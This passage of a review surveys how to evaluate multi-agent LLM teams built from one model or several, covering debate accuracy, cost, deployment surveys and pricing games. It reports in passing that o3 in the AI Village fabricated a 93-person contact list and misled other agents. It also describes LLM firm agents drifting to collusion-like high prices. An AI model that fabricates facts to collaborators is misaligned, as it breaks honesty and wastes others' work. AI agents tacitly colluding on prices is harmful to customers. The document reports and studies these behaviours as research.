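MACE's lead over the fixed arrangement on maths fell from 4.6 points with four different models to 1.7 with five copies of one model. Choi and colleagues also measured regret, the reward that agents lose by not consulting the best available peer. With the copies, MACE's advantage in regret largely vanished, as expected when every peer is about equally good. An evaluator who tested only copies would have seen little reason to use MACE.

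The researchers' theory supports the same conclusion. They construct a case in which an agent that tries each peer once and then always picks the apparent best has an expected regret of at least δ(T − 1)/8 after T rounds, where δ is the average distance of the peers' abilities from their mean. If the peers are identical, δ is zero, so this lower bound is also zero.

On this account, the agents need to differ enough from one another, and using several models does not ensure that they do. In a team of GPT-5, GPT-4 and two small versions of GPT-5.4, MACE had about the same regret as agents that made their own choices, though its final accuracy was higher, at 74.7% against 72.7%. By contrast, MACE clearly outperformed random choice among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B when each copy had a different passage of text and only some passages helped to answer the question. An evaluator can therefore test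 some methods of this kind on a single model if the agents have different information.

### Saving money on easier roles

Mixing models may make a team cheaper even if it does not improve accuracy. Running every agent on one model means paying for a strong model in easy roles or accepting a weak one in hard roles.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions by searching for information. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The paper compared a team running entirely on a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) with one that kept this model for the verifier and used a 3-billion-parameter model for the other two roles. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the mixed team's estimated cost was 41.8% lower and its response time 31.6%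 lower.

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, October 2026) presents UniMASO, a system that automatically searches for a prompt and a model for each role, using a pool of five models. It most often selected the small Qwen3.5-9B for processing and summarising text, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for reasoning and checking.

With a central coordinator, UniMASO's mixed-model team averaged 70.40% on five benchmarks. The best same-model team, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with optimised prompts, averaged 69.79%. The accuracy gain is negligible, but the mixed team cost 85.2% less to run, with tokens weighted by each model's price. Mixing models brought the team's cost down to about that of a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with an optimised prompt, which scored 68.25%, about two points lower than the mixed team.

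Choosing the prompts and models together also helped. When Cai and colleagues optimised the prompts first and assigned the models afterwards, the average fell to 66.39% and the running cost doubled. They suggest that the prompts may have suited the original models better than their replacements. If so, an evaluator who swaps new models into a team tuned for one model may underestimate what a mixed team can do.

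### The objection from free choice

Defenders of same-model testing can reply that if each method can choose its own models, the winner may simply have had better ones, which is the confound that same-model testing was meant to remove. UniMASO's result is good evidence about the cost of a whole system, but it does not show that UniMASO's agents coordinate better than those in the same-model teams.

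Choosing a mix also takes a search, which gives the mixed-model side more chances to find a winning team. Ye and colleagues say that assigning models to roles took less than a minute, but they relied on their 1.7 million earlier evaluations. They also tried five plausible mixes without using those results. On a maths test, three did slightly better than the best same-model team, one did slightly worse, and one scored only 24.8%. An evaluator who tried all five and reported only the best would give a very different impression from one who picked a mix at random.

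The search can use questions from the test itself. Cai and colleagues tuned UniMASO on 50 questions from each benchmark's evaluation set, though without the answers. This seems to have made little difference. When they tuned on one maths benchmark and tested on another, accuracy fell by 1.2 points in one direction and rose by 0.2 in the other.

The random draw used by Zhang and colleagues avoids much of this objection because every method had the same two models with the same odds, and nobody chose which model went where. But its gains over the better same-model team were at most 2.4 points. The carefully chosen mixes of Ye and colleagues gained more, though it is unclear how much of that came from combining models and how much from the search. Giving every method the same pool of models and the same search budget would help to separate these effects, but it would require many more runs.

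## The case for choosing the design to fit the claim

The UniMASO comparison illustrates that an experiment can be fair for judging a system's cost but not for judging how well its agents coordinate. The third position therefore holds that evaluators should decide what they want to claim before choosing between one model and several.

Zhu and colleagues make this argument about single agents in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on a benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is evidence about the models, at least within that scaffold. But if each ran in a separately tuned agent, the gap is evidence about the complete agents, and the higher-scoring agent may not have the better model.

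### Candidate boundary and condition policy

On this account, which claims a score can support depends on two decisions. One is where to draw the candidate boundary, which separates the thing being compared from the test conditions. If the candidate is a base model, the prompts, memory and tools are test conditions and must be the same for every model. If the candidate is a complete agent, they are part of the candidate, and each developer may choose them freely.

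The other decision is the condition policy, which covers everything outside the boundary. The evaluator can keep those conditions fixed, match them closely, or vary them over a range she announces in advance. Any other important difference between the candidates is a confound.

Combining the two kinds of candidate with the two policies gives four classes of comparison:

| Candidate | Conditions fixed or matched | Conditions varied as announced |
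|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model does better in this scaffold? | Does the answer hold in other scaffolds or environments? |
| Complete agent | Which agent does better under these rules? | Does the answer hold in other environments or with other budgets? |

The boundary also determines what counts as a test of robustness. Rewriting the prompt can show whether a model's score is robust, but if the prompt is part of the candidate, rewriting it produces a different agent.

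Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow and on the same mounting. The results hold for those conditions but are not guaranteed to hold for others. Zhu and colleagues also draw on motorsport, where a test bench can compare two engines under a set load, whereas a Formula 1 lap time depends on the rest of the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy as well. Both measurements are valid, but a faster lap does not prove that the car has the better engine.

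Choosing a common scaffold is harder than setting an airflow, because many scaffolds were developed around one model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Some reported that they had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that switching to a newer one could break the agent, so one team kept old models running alongside their replacements. Zhu and colleagues accept that no common scaffold is neutral. They advise against assuming that a commercial product can serve as a common scaffold, because testing a different model in it may mainly measure how compatible the two are.

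### Extending the framework to groups

Their argument concerns single agents, so applying it to groups goes beyond what they claim. In a group, the evaluator also has to decide whether an agent's partners are part of the candidate being tested or part of the test conditions. If she is comparing coordination methods, the base models are test conditions, whether she uses one model or a fixed mixture. If she is comparing finished systems, the models are part of each candidate and may differ.

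Self-play causes a problem when the candidate is one agent that will have to work with others. Write s(A, P) for the score of agent A with partners P. Self-play compares s(A, A) with s(B, B), so the partners change whenever the candidate does:

s(A, A) − s(B, B) = [s(A, A) − s(B, A)] + [s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two agents when both work with A. The second is the difference the partner makes to B. Agent A could therefore win in self-play just because it is an easy partner. Testing both agents with the same partners removes the second bracket. Self-play remains the right test when the candidate is a whole team of copies, as when a company runs every agent on one model.

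The same reasoning gives a design for each of the main questions that people ask about groups:

| Question | What the test compares | What stays the same | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which coordination method is better? | Methods | Base models, tools and budget | Run every method on one shared model, then repeat on others or on a fixed mixture |
| Which model works best with copies of itself? | Same-model teams | Scaffolds and coordination method | Build one team per model |
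| Which model is the best partner for strangers? | Focal agents | The set of partners | Pair each focal agent with the same unfamiliar agents |
| Which complete system should a customer buy? | Products, including their models | Tasks, scoring and spending limit | Test each product as sold |
| What will a population of agents do? | Populations with different compositions | Rules, roles and starting conditions | Run the expected mix several times, and other mixes for comparison |

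An evaluator who claims that a coordination method works "in general" is claiming that it is robust, so she has to vary the composition as well as the shared model.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied the population question in *Emergence World* by running simulated towns for 15 days. Agents had to maintain their resources and could vote on proposals to change the rules or permanently remove other agents. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth combined different models. The towns started with the same roles and conditions, but their outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of the entire population.

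Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents that ran on the same models in the single-model towns. If that is typical, nobody can predict how a mixed population will behave by averaging the results of single-model ones. But each composition had only one town, so chance events early in a run could have caused some of the differences. The agents also had access to live news and the internet, which makes the runs harder to repeat.

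### Which deployments mix models

How people use agents partly determines which of these questions matters most. A company that builds its own system can put every agent on one model or buy them all from one vendor. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that multi-agent products mostly coordinated agents from a single provider. On a shared platform or in a market, by contrast, each agent's owner chooses a model without consulting the others.

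Even a single vendor's system can mix models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents working in parallel. In the company's main comparison, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better on an internal test than a single Opus 4 agent.

The comparison changed several things at once. The team had more agents, a second model and the ability to search in parallel. It probably also used far more tokens, since Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems generally use about 15 times as many as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. That percentage may not apply to the internal test, but it makes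 extra token use a likely cause of much of the gain.

The comparison is reasonable for a customer choosing between the two systems, provided she also considers the cost. It is weak evidence that several agents work better than one at equal effort, and it does not show what mixing Opus with Sonnet contributed. To find out, Anthropic would have had to test an all-Opus team, an all-Sonnet team, and a single agent with the team's token budget.

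In Microsoft's report-writing agent, Researcher, GPT writes a draft and Claude, a rival vendor's model, checks and improves it. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, this arrangement, called Critique, is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft employee gauravanand (2026) reports that Critique beat the single-model version by 2.58 points on factual accuracy and 3.33 on breadth and depth of analysis, in a test on 100 research tasks with five runs each.

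Here too, a customer learns which version writes better reports, although the post gives no costs. The published results do not include a version in which GPT reviews its own draft, so the gain could come from simply having a second pass, regardless of which model does it.

Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 show that many companies use several models, which is a different matter from mixing them in one group:

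| Source | Finding | Why it does not settle how common mixed teams are |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 59% of deployed agents used several models and 41% used one | Only 22 respondents answered, and a speech model counts as another model |
| Staufer and colleagues | 9 of 30 leading agent products let users choose between providers | A user may choose one provider for everything |
| Databricks | 78% of companies used at least two model families | The models may do unrelated jobs |
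| Datadog | More than 70% of organisations used three or more models | Most requests to agents made only one service call |

The product count comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The company-wide figures come from customer data in Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) and Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*. None of these surveys records which model each agent in a group uses, so the share of deployed groups that mix models is unknown. Pan and colleagues also found that about 93% of the deployed agents in their survey served people, which suggests that few worked mainly for other software in 2025.

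Agents on shared platforms are more likely to run on a mix of models. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch, opened in January 2026. It had 2,852,409 agents on 3 March 2026, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026), and their owners could run them on Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral, DeepSeek or other models. But *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agents' configuration files stay on private installations, so outsiders would find it hard to determine the mix of models even there.

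Letting owners choose their agents' models does not guarantee much variety, either. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If owners chose independently among three equally popular models, two randomly paired agents would share a model a third of the time.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from rival companies work side by side. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and access to a group chat. The organisers set goals such as running an event or selling merchandise, and they add leading new models as companies release them. They give all the agents the same scaffold, with a few exceptions such as extra reminders for Gemini agents about how to click on things.

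The agents in the Village have similar scaffolds but different partners, which makes it harder to compare their models. The organisers usually put the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and the remaining models in another. A model in the stronger room therefore has stronger partners, which could raise its results.

Partners can also lower an agent's performance. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025*, Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents that it existed, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. She warns that the Village's findings about which models perform best depend on the group as well as the models. The Village also usually has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a habit could come from the model or from that copy's history. Tekofsky therefore treats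 events in the Village as proof that something can happen, without inferring how often it does.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the Village as an outside observer when it had 27 agents. She considers it more realistic than the AI companies' own tools for coordinating agents, some of which require every agent to belong to one model family. Her view is plausible for work that crosses company boundaries, but a same-model team may be the more realistic test for a business that buys all its agents from one vendor. The Village also differs from an open market, because one organiser supplies the scaffolds and usually sets a common goal.

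### Fixing the claim in advance

If every design suits some claim, a developer can run the experiment first and choose the claim afterwards. She can call the test a comparison of complete systems if her mixed-model team wins, or report only the same-model results and call them a comparison of methods if it loses.

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring evaluators to state the question before choosing what to control. To make this work, an evaluator could publish the claim, the candidates and the deciding comparison before she sees any results, then report every comparison she planned. She also needs to publish her choice of baseline in advance, because it can change the conclusion. AgentVerse's random mix looked like an improvement over the average same-model team but not over the better one.

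A claim stated in advance may still not be worth testing. An evaluator can announce that one method will beat another on GPT-4.1 with a particular set of prompts, and then confirm it, but a reader whose agents run on four other models will learn little from the result. Zhu and colleagues offer rules for matching conclusions to tests, and they concede that no finite set of conditions can establish robustness in every deployment. Their paper reports no experiments of its own, so it leaves open how often the different designs would lead to different conclusions.

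### The demand for a single ranking

Zhu and colleagues would rank base models and complete agents separately, even though people choosing a model or product often want a single list. Within each ranking, they would show how well the results hold up when conditions change. The rankings could appear side by side but shouldn't be averaged into one score, because an average would hide cases where one model leads in the common scaffold and a different model powers the best complete agent.

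This leaves a buyer with several lists and no obvious way to choose between them. One answer is to build a ranking for her particular use. Suppose that two models have these invented scores:

| Model | Working with copies | Working with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 72 |

If a share w of an agent's partners will be copies, the expected scores are 80w + 60(1 − w) for A and 70w + 72(1 − w) for B. Model A scores higher when w is above 6/11, or about 55%. A company that runs everything on one model has w = 1 and should choose A. On a platform where a third of the partners are copies, B leads by about 71 to 67.

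A single ranking is therefore possible for a stated deployment if the buyer can estimate w. The weighted average also assumes that each partner affects the score separately. The mixed town in *Emergence World* gives reason to doubt this for large populations, where agents may change one another's behaviour over time.

### What would settle the disagreement

The choice between the three positions would matter much less if results from same-model groups usually held for mixed groups. An evaluator could then save money by testing with one model and still apply her conclusions widely. If the results often changed, she would need to test mixed groups to support any claim about mixed deployments.

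Several empirical questions bear on the choice of design. Do teams that mix models answer more accurately than the best same-model team at the same cost, and do the same coordination methods work best in both? Do pricing agents that all run on one model reach the same prices as agents whose owners chose different models? Does an agent that cooperates with its copies, or resists their attempts to persuade it, do the same with agents running on other models? Do different models make mistakes that are different enough for one to catch what another misses?

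## Whether mixed teams answer more accurately

Studies that use questions with checkable answers disagree about whether mixing models makes a team more accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing mixed teams with different baselines. Suppose a team of copies of one model scores 80, a team of copies of a second model scores 60, and a team that mixes the two scores 68. The mixed team is 2 points below the average of the two same-model teams, 12 points below the better one and 8 points above the worse one.

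The right baseline depends on what the developer would do otherwise. If she could run every agent on the better model, she should compare the mixed team with the best same-model team. If she can't tell in advance which model is better, the average accuracy of the same-model teams is what she could expect from picking a model at random. The worst same-model team is a sensible baseline only if she already uses the weaker model and wants to know whether adding agents on the stronger one would help.

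The best same-model score can be slightly inflated, because an evaluator who tries many models on a few questions and keeps the highest score is partly selecting for luck. She can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the model and another to compare the teams.

### Between the worst and the best

In M3MAD-Bench, Li and colleagues built mixed teams of three agents from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested ordinary collaborative debate, the adversarial Div-MAD, and DMAD, which gives each agent a different reasoning strategy. The table shows average accuracy over three text data sets and three that include images.

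| Data | Method | Worst same-model team (%) | Mixed team (%) | Best same-model team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Collaborative debate | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Text | Div-MAD | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Text | DMAD | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Images | Collaborative debate | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Images | Div-MAD | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Images | DMAD | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Four of the six mixed-team results fall between those of the worst and best same-model teams, one ties with the best, and one beats it by 3.6 points. That win is doubtful because, in the study's main results, Div-MAD running only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 49.5% on the same three image data sets, which would make the comparison a tie.

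Based on averages calculated from the main results, the mixed team beat the average same-model score in all six cases, by roughly 4 to 12 points. The gains were largest on images, where one very weak model, LLaVA-Next-7B, pulled the average down. Depending on the baseline, a researcher could use the same experiment to report that mixing always helps or that it almost never does.

### Two losses, a large loss and a large gain

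The baseline does not explain every bad result for mixed teams. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) built teams of ten agents, five on each of two models. The agents debated for three rounds and then voted. The two tests were GSM-Hard, which has school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

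| Models | Test | Weaker same-model team (%) | Better same-model team (%) | Mixed team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 58.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 60.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 |

The mixed team lost to the better same-model team in three of the four debates, and in those three it also scored below the average of the two same-model teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the tests with each agent revising its own answer alone instead of discussing it, and the mixed team again lost three times out of four.

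On GSM-Hard, the Qwen-Llama team scored 25.1 points below the Qwen team and also scored below the Llama team. Discussion cannot explain the whole loss, because before the agents exchanged answers, at least one member of the mixed team was right on only 19.3% of the questions, compared with 39.7% for the Qwen team and 45.3% for the Llama team. Five agents of each kind should not do so much worse than ten of either, so something else probably contributed. The choice of questions may be one cause, since the mixed teams had a single run on 100 questions while the Qwen team had three runs on 1,017.

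The Llama-Ministral team beat the better same-model team on GSM-Hard by 22.7 points. Part of this gain arose because copies of Ministral debate badly with one another on that test. When a Ministral agent had the right answer and then read its copies' answers, it switched to a wrong one 70% of the time. But the mixed team also beat Ministral agents revising alone, which scored 48.3%, by 13.7 points. The mixed team's discussion also seems to have produced new right answers, because the share of questions on which at least one agent was right rose from 54% to 67%.

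### Outvoting the best member

A mixed team can do worse than its best model even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. The strongest is right 80% of the time, and the other two are each right with probability p. The vote is right if the strongest agent is right and at least one other agrees, or if the strongest is wrong and both others are right:

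chance that the vote is right = 0.8[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.2p²

Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, their errors are independent, and the strongest agent is right 80% of the time. If the two weaker agents are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right 74.4% of the time, so the team would do better to use the strongest agent's answer alone. If they are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right 82.6% of the time. The vote is more accurate than the strongest agent only if the weaker agents are each right more than two-thirds of the time. Below that, they overrule the strongest agent more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

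Discussion can make this worse, because agents tend to move towards the majority. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ordinary debates among copies of Qwen3-8B. Depending on the test, agents with a right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer in 22.5% to 51.4% of cases, while agents with a wrong answer switched to a right majority's answer in 65.2% to 79.3%. Following the majority may therefore help the average agent, but it can make the team miss questions that only its best member can answer.

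Mixed teams may resist a wrong majority better than same-model teams do. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, report that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while same-model teams overturned 42.9%. Their study is the largest test of mixed debate covered here, with 80 teams of three different models from a pool of 19 open models. The tests covered arithmetic, school maths, academic knowledge and common sense.

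Ferreira and colleagues classed the models as strong, middling or weak by their scores when working alone. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling models 87.0% and teams of three weak models 75.6%. The other combinations ranked in the order their members' strength would predict. The researchers found no further benefit from including more model families in a team.

The researchers also built three-agent teams from two models, with two agents running on one model and the third on the other. These teams averaged 83.0% when the stronger model had two agents and 79.8% when the weaker one did, so giving the weaker model the extra vote lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

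### Mixing without discussion

Ferreira and colleagues used another baseline to separate the benefit of having several models from the benefit of letting them debate. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers collected nine independent answers from the same three models in the same proportions and took the most common one. Voting averaged 89.4% accuracy and debate averaged 88.4%. Debate did better in only 83 of 320 combinations of team and test, and a second set of questions gave a similar gap of 0.9 points.

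Some mixed teams of weak or middling models did make large gains. In 19 combinations, the team's score after debate was at least 10 points higher than its best member's solo score. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with the vote. However, the team's score draws on nine answers and the best member's on only one, so a vote over nine answers from the best member would be a fairer baseline.

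### Recognising the better answer

A team that contains a right answer still has to choose it. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, call this the selection bottleneck and use it to explain why studies of mixing conflict. In their model, M is the average quality of a mixed team's answers, O is the average quality of the best answer in each set, and s measures how good the team is at choosing. A team that picks at random has s = 0, and one that always picks the best answer has s = 1:

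quality of the chosen answer = sO + (1 − s)M

If the best single model has average quality B, with B between M and O, mixing helps only when s is above a threshold:

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

Suppose two models' answers have average quality 80 and 60, and the better answer to each question averages 90. Then M = 70, B = 80 and O = 90, so s* = 0.5. The team has to capture half of the possible improvement over a random pick to match its stronger model. If the team scored 68, s would be −0.1, which is worse than choosing at random.

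Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 tasks, including coding, policy analysis, creative writing and logic. Most of the tasks had no single correct answer, so AI judges compared each output with one answer from Claude Opus. The mixed team was Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score of 0.5 means the output was no better or worse than the single Opus answer.

| Team | How it produced the final answer | Score from original judges | Score from independent judges |
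|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Opus | Judges chose one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed | Judges chose one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Mixed | Agents voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed | Another model blended the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The judges who originally scored the answers had also chosen the winners in the first two rows, which probably inflated the mixed team's score. When independent judges did the scoring, the mixed team's lead over the copies shrank from about 0.30 to 0.11. The mixed team still benefited only when judges chose the answer, and blending did worst with both panels.

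The comparison with Opus does not show whether the mixed team beat its best member, because GPT-5.4 or Gemini might have been better than Opus at these tasks. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the independent judges' score to 0.726. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they did not plan the Haiku comparison in advance.

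Their model also assumes that a selector gains nothing by choosing among copies. The independent judges did rate every Opus copy as equal to the single Opus answer, but the assumption fails on maths problems whose answers can be checked. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, one Qwen agent answered 25.6% of GSM-Hard questions correctly, while at least one of ten copies was right on 39.7% before any discussion. A good selector would improve that same-model team too, so a mixed team would need a higher s to beat it than the formula implies.

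The debates on checkable questions could have been much more accurate with better selection among the agents' answers. After the Qwen-Llama team discussed MMLU-Hard, at least one agent was right on 65.0% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 48.3%. Before the discussion, at least one agent was right on 74.7%, so discussion had also removed some right answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and found that in 17% of them, an agent had given a right answer but the final step didn't choose it.

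### Different prompts or different models

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) recommends separating the effect of model diversity from that of the debate method. Wu and colleagues did this by running the same debate at four levels of diversity. The agents used either one shared model or three different ones, and either the default prompt or different personas, such as a careful reader or a reasoner who works by elimination.

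The small models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, with Qwen3-8B as the shared model. The large ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude as the shared model. Each figure is an average over four tests, which were harder for the large models.

| Level | Models | Personas | Small models (%) | Large models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | None | 70.2 | 44.6 |
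| 2 | Same | Different | 71.4 | 48.5 |
| 3 | Different | None | 77.4 | 60.9 |
| 4 | Different | Different | 79.0 | 63.0 |

Changing the models helped much more than changing the personas. Among the large models, different personas added 3.9 points and different models added 16.3. But each group used only one model as its baseline, so the gain from mixing models may have come from adding models that were better at the tests. On the 2024 AIME, for example, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 86.7% when the team included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as well as Claude.

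Personas do not always help. Ferreira and colleagues gave small models unconventional personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and accuracy usually fell. Teams with three nearly identical personas did worst, scoring 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions than an ordinary debate. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from using such personas at all, and varying them recovers part of it.

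### How many different answers a team provides

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much variety remains in a team's answers after debate. They named the effect after early research on people, which found that output per person falls as groups grow. Their main measure of effective team size is 1 if all N agents give the same answer and N if every answer is different. They fitted this formula to teams of up to 30 agents:

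effective team size = N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

When β is zero, this has the same form as the effective-number formula for correlated errors, with c in place of the correlation, so its limit is 1/c as the number of agents grows. In debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B, β was very close to zero, and the limits were about 1.2 on MMLU-Hard, 1.8 on GSM-Hard and 1.2 on the graduate-level science test GPQA.

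Teams that combined Qwen with Llama and Ministral had higher limits, of about 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8. But comparing them with Qwen alone favors mixed teams, because copies of Qwen agree unusually often. On GPQA, copies of Llama alone also had a limit of about 1.8, so the three-model team was no more varied than the most varied same-model team. On MMLU-Hard, the three-model team's limit was slightly higher, at 1.9 against 1.6.

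More variety does not necessarily mean more accuracy, because on maths problems with open-ended answers, agents can increase this measure by giving different wrong numbers. The result suggests that mixing may help more as models improve, since copies of the larger Qwen2.5-32B were even more alike, with limits of about 1.0 on both multiple-choice tests. But Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test mixed teams of that size.

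### Whether the same method still wins

An evaluator who only wants to rank coordination methods needs the order to stay the same in mixed teams, even if the scores change. The order usually stayed the same in these studies. On the text data in M3MAD-Bench, collaborative debate came first, DMAD second and Div-MAD last in both the mixed teams and the best same-model teams. On the image data, DMAD led collaborative debate by 0.6 points in the best same-model teams but trailed it by 3.6 in the mixed teams.

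Wu and colleagues mainly tested DEAR, a system that learns which peers each agent should read. It beat ordinary debate on every test at all four levels of diversity, but among the large models without personas, its average lead fell from 10.2 points with copies of Claude to 4.7 with three different models. This may be partly because the mixed teams had less room to improve on the AIME.

Revising alone scored higher than debating in all six of Bertalanič and Fortuna's same-model comparisons, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. It also scored higher in three of the four mixed-team comparisons. The exception was the Llama-Ministral team on GSM-Hard, where debating scored 62.0% and revising alone scored 50.0%. An evaluator who had tested only same-model teams of Llama or Ministral would have recommended the wrong method for that mixed team.

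### When mixing is worth trying

A developer has most reason to mix models when several are about equally good at the task and she can reliably check their answers. For example, good tests for a programming problem can identify a working solution even if most of the team got it wrong. Mixing can also help when copies of a model work badly together, as with Ministral, or when different models suit different roles, as in X-MAS. If one model is clearly better throughout and the team decides by simple vote, she should probably use that model for every agent.

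A vote among independent answers is a sensible starting point, since discussion rarely improved on it in Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams. In their same-model tests, debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote over the same number of answers.

The evidence for this advice comes largely from small open models. The mixed teams in M3MAD-Bench and in both studies by Bertalanič and Fortuna used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues included some larger models, but all were open and most had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Maryanskyy and colleagues used leading commercial models, mostly on tasks without checkable answers. Only Wu and colleagues tested leading commercial models on checkable questions, and they did not compare the mixed team with teams made up of copies of each member.

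## Whether same-model markets predict mixed markets

Pricing experiments are the most direct test of whether same-model results carry over to mixed groups. Researchers can keep the market and instructions fixed, change only which models run the firms, and compare each mixed market with the same-model markets for each of its models. Because the agents are rivals and have no joint answer to score, the main outcome is how far their prices and profits rise above competitive levels.

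### The pricing game

In each period of the game, every firm sets a price without knowing what the others will charge. Customers then divide themselves among the firms, and each firm learns its own sales and profit and everyone's prices. The agents cannot talk to each other and do not know the formula for demand. With four firms that each pay 1 to make a unit, firm i's share of the customers is:

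share of firm i = exp[(2 − pᵢ)/0.25] / {1 + sum over all four firms of exp[(2 − pⱼ)/0.25]}

Here pᵢ is the firm's price, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing.

At the competitive price, 1.33, no firm could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, 2.05, is what one owner of all four firms would charge. Each firm earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. High prices are hard to sustain because a firm can earn more by undercutting the others. If one firm lowers its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08.

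The collusion index measures how much of the possible gain from high prices the firms obtain:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. "Collusion" here describes only the outcome and doesn't require the agents to agree to anything. A low score doesn't prove that the firms competed, because profits also fall when prices are so high that customers leave. If all four firms charged 3.00, the index would be about −0.4.

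Economists first used this game to study simpler learning programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adapted it for language models. They had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts they compared. In a 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, between the two-firm competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the firms took about 43% of the monopoly gain. In each of these markets, both firms ran on the same model.

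### Four models in eleven markets

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used the four-firm game to test what happens when the models differ. It used the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Every agent received the same prompt, a table of the last 20 periods and its own short notes, and ran at the lowest reasoning level available.

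Lee tested four same-model markets, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with a different model in every firm. Lee ran each of these 11 compositions 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if no more than five of those periods included a noticeable price change by any firm.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average index of the members' same-model markets | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
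|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
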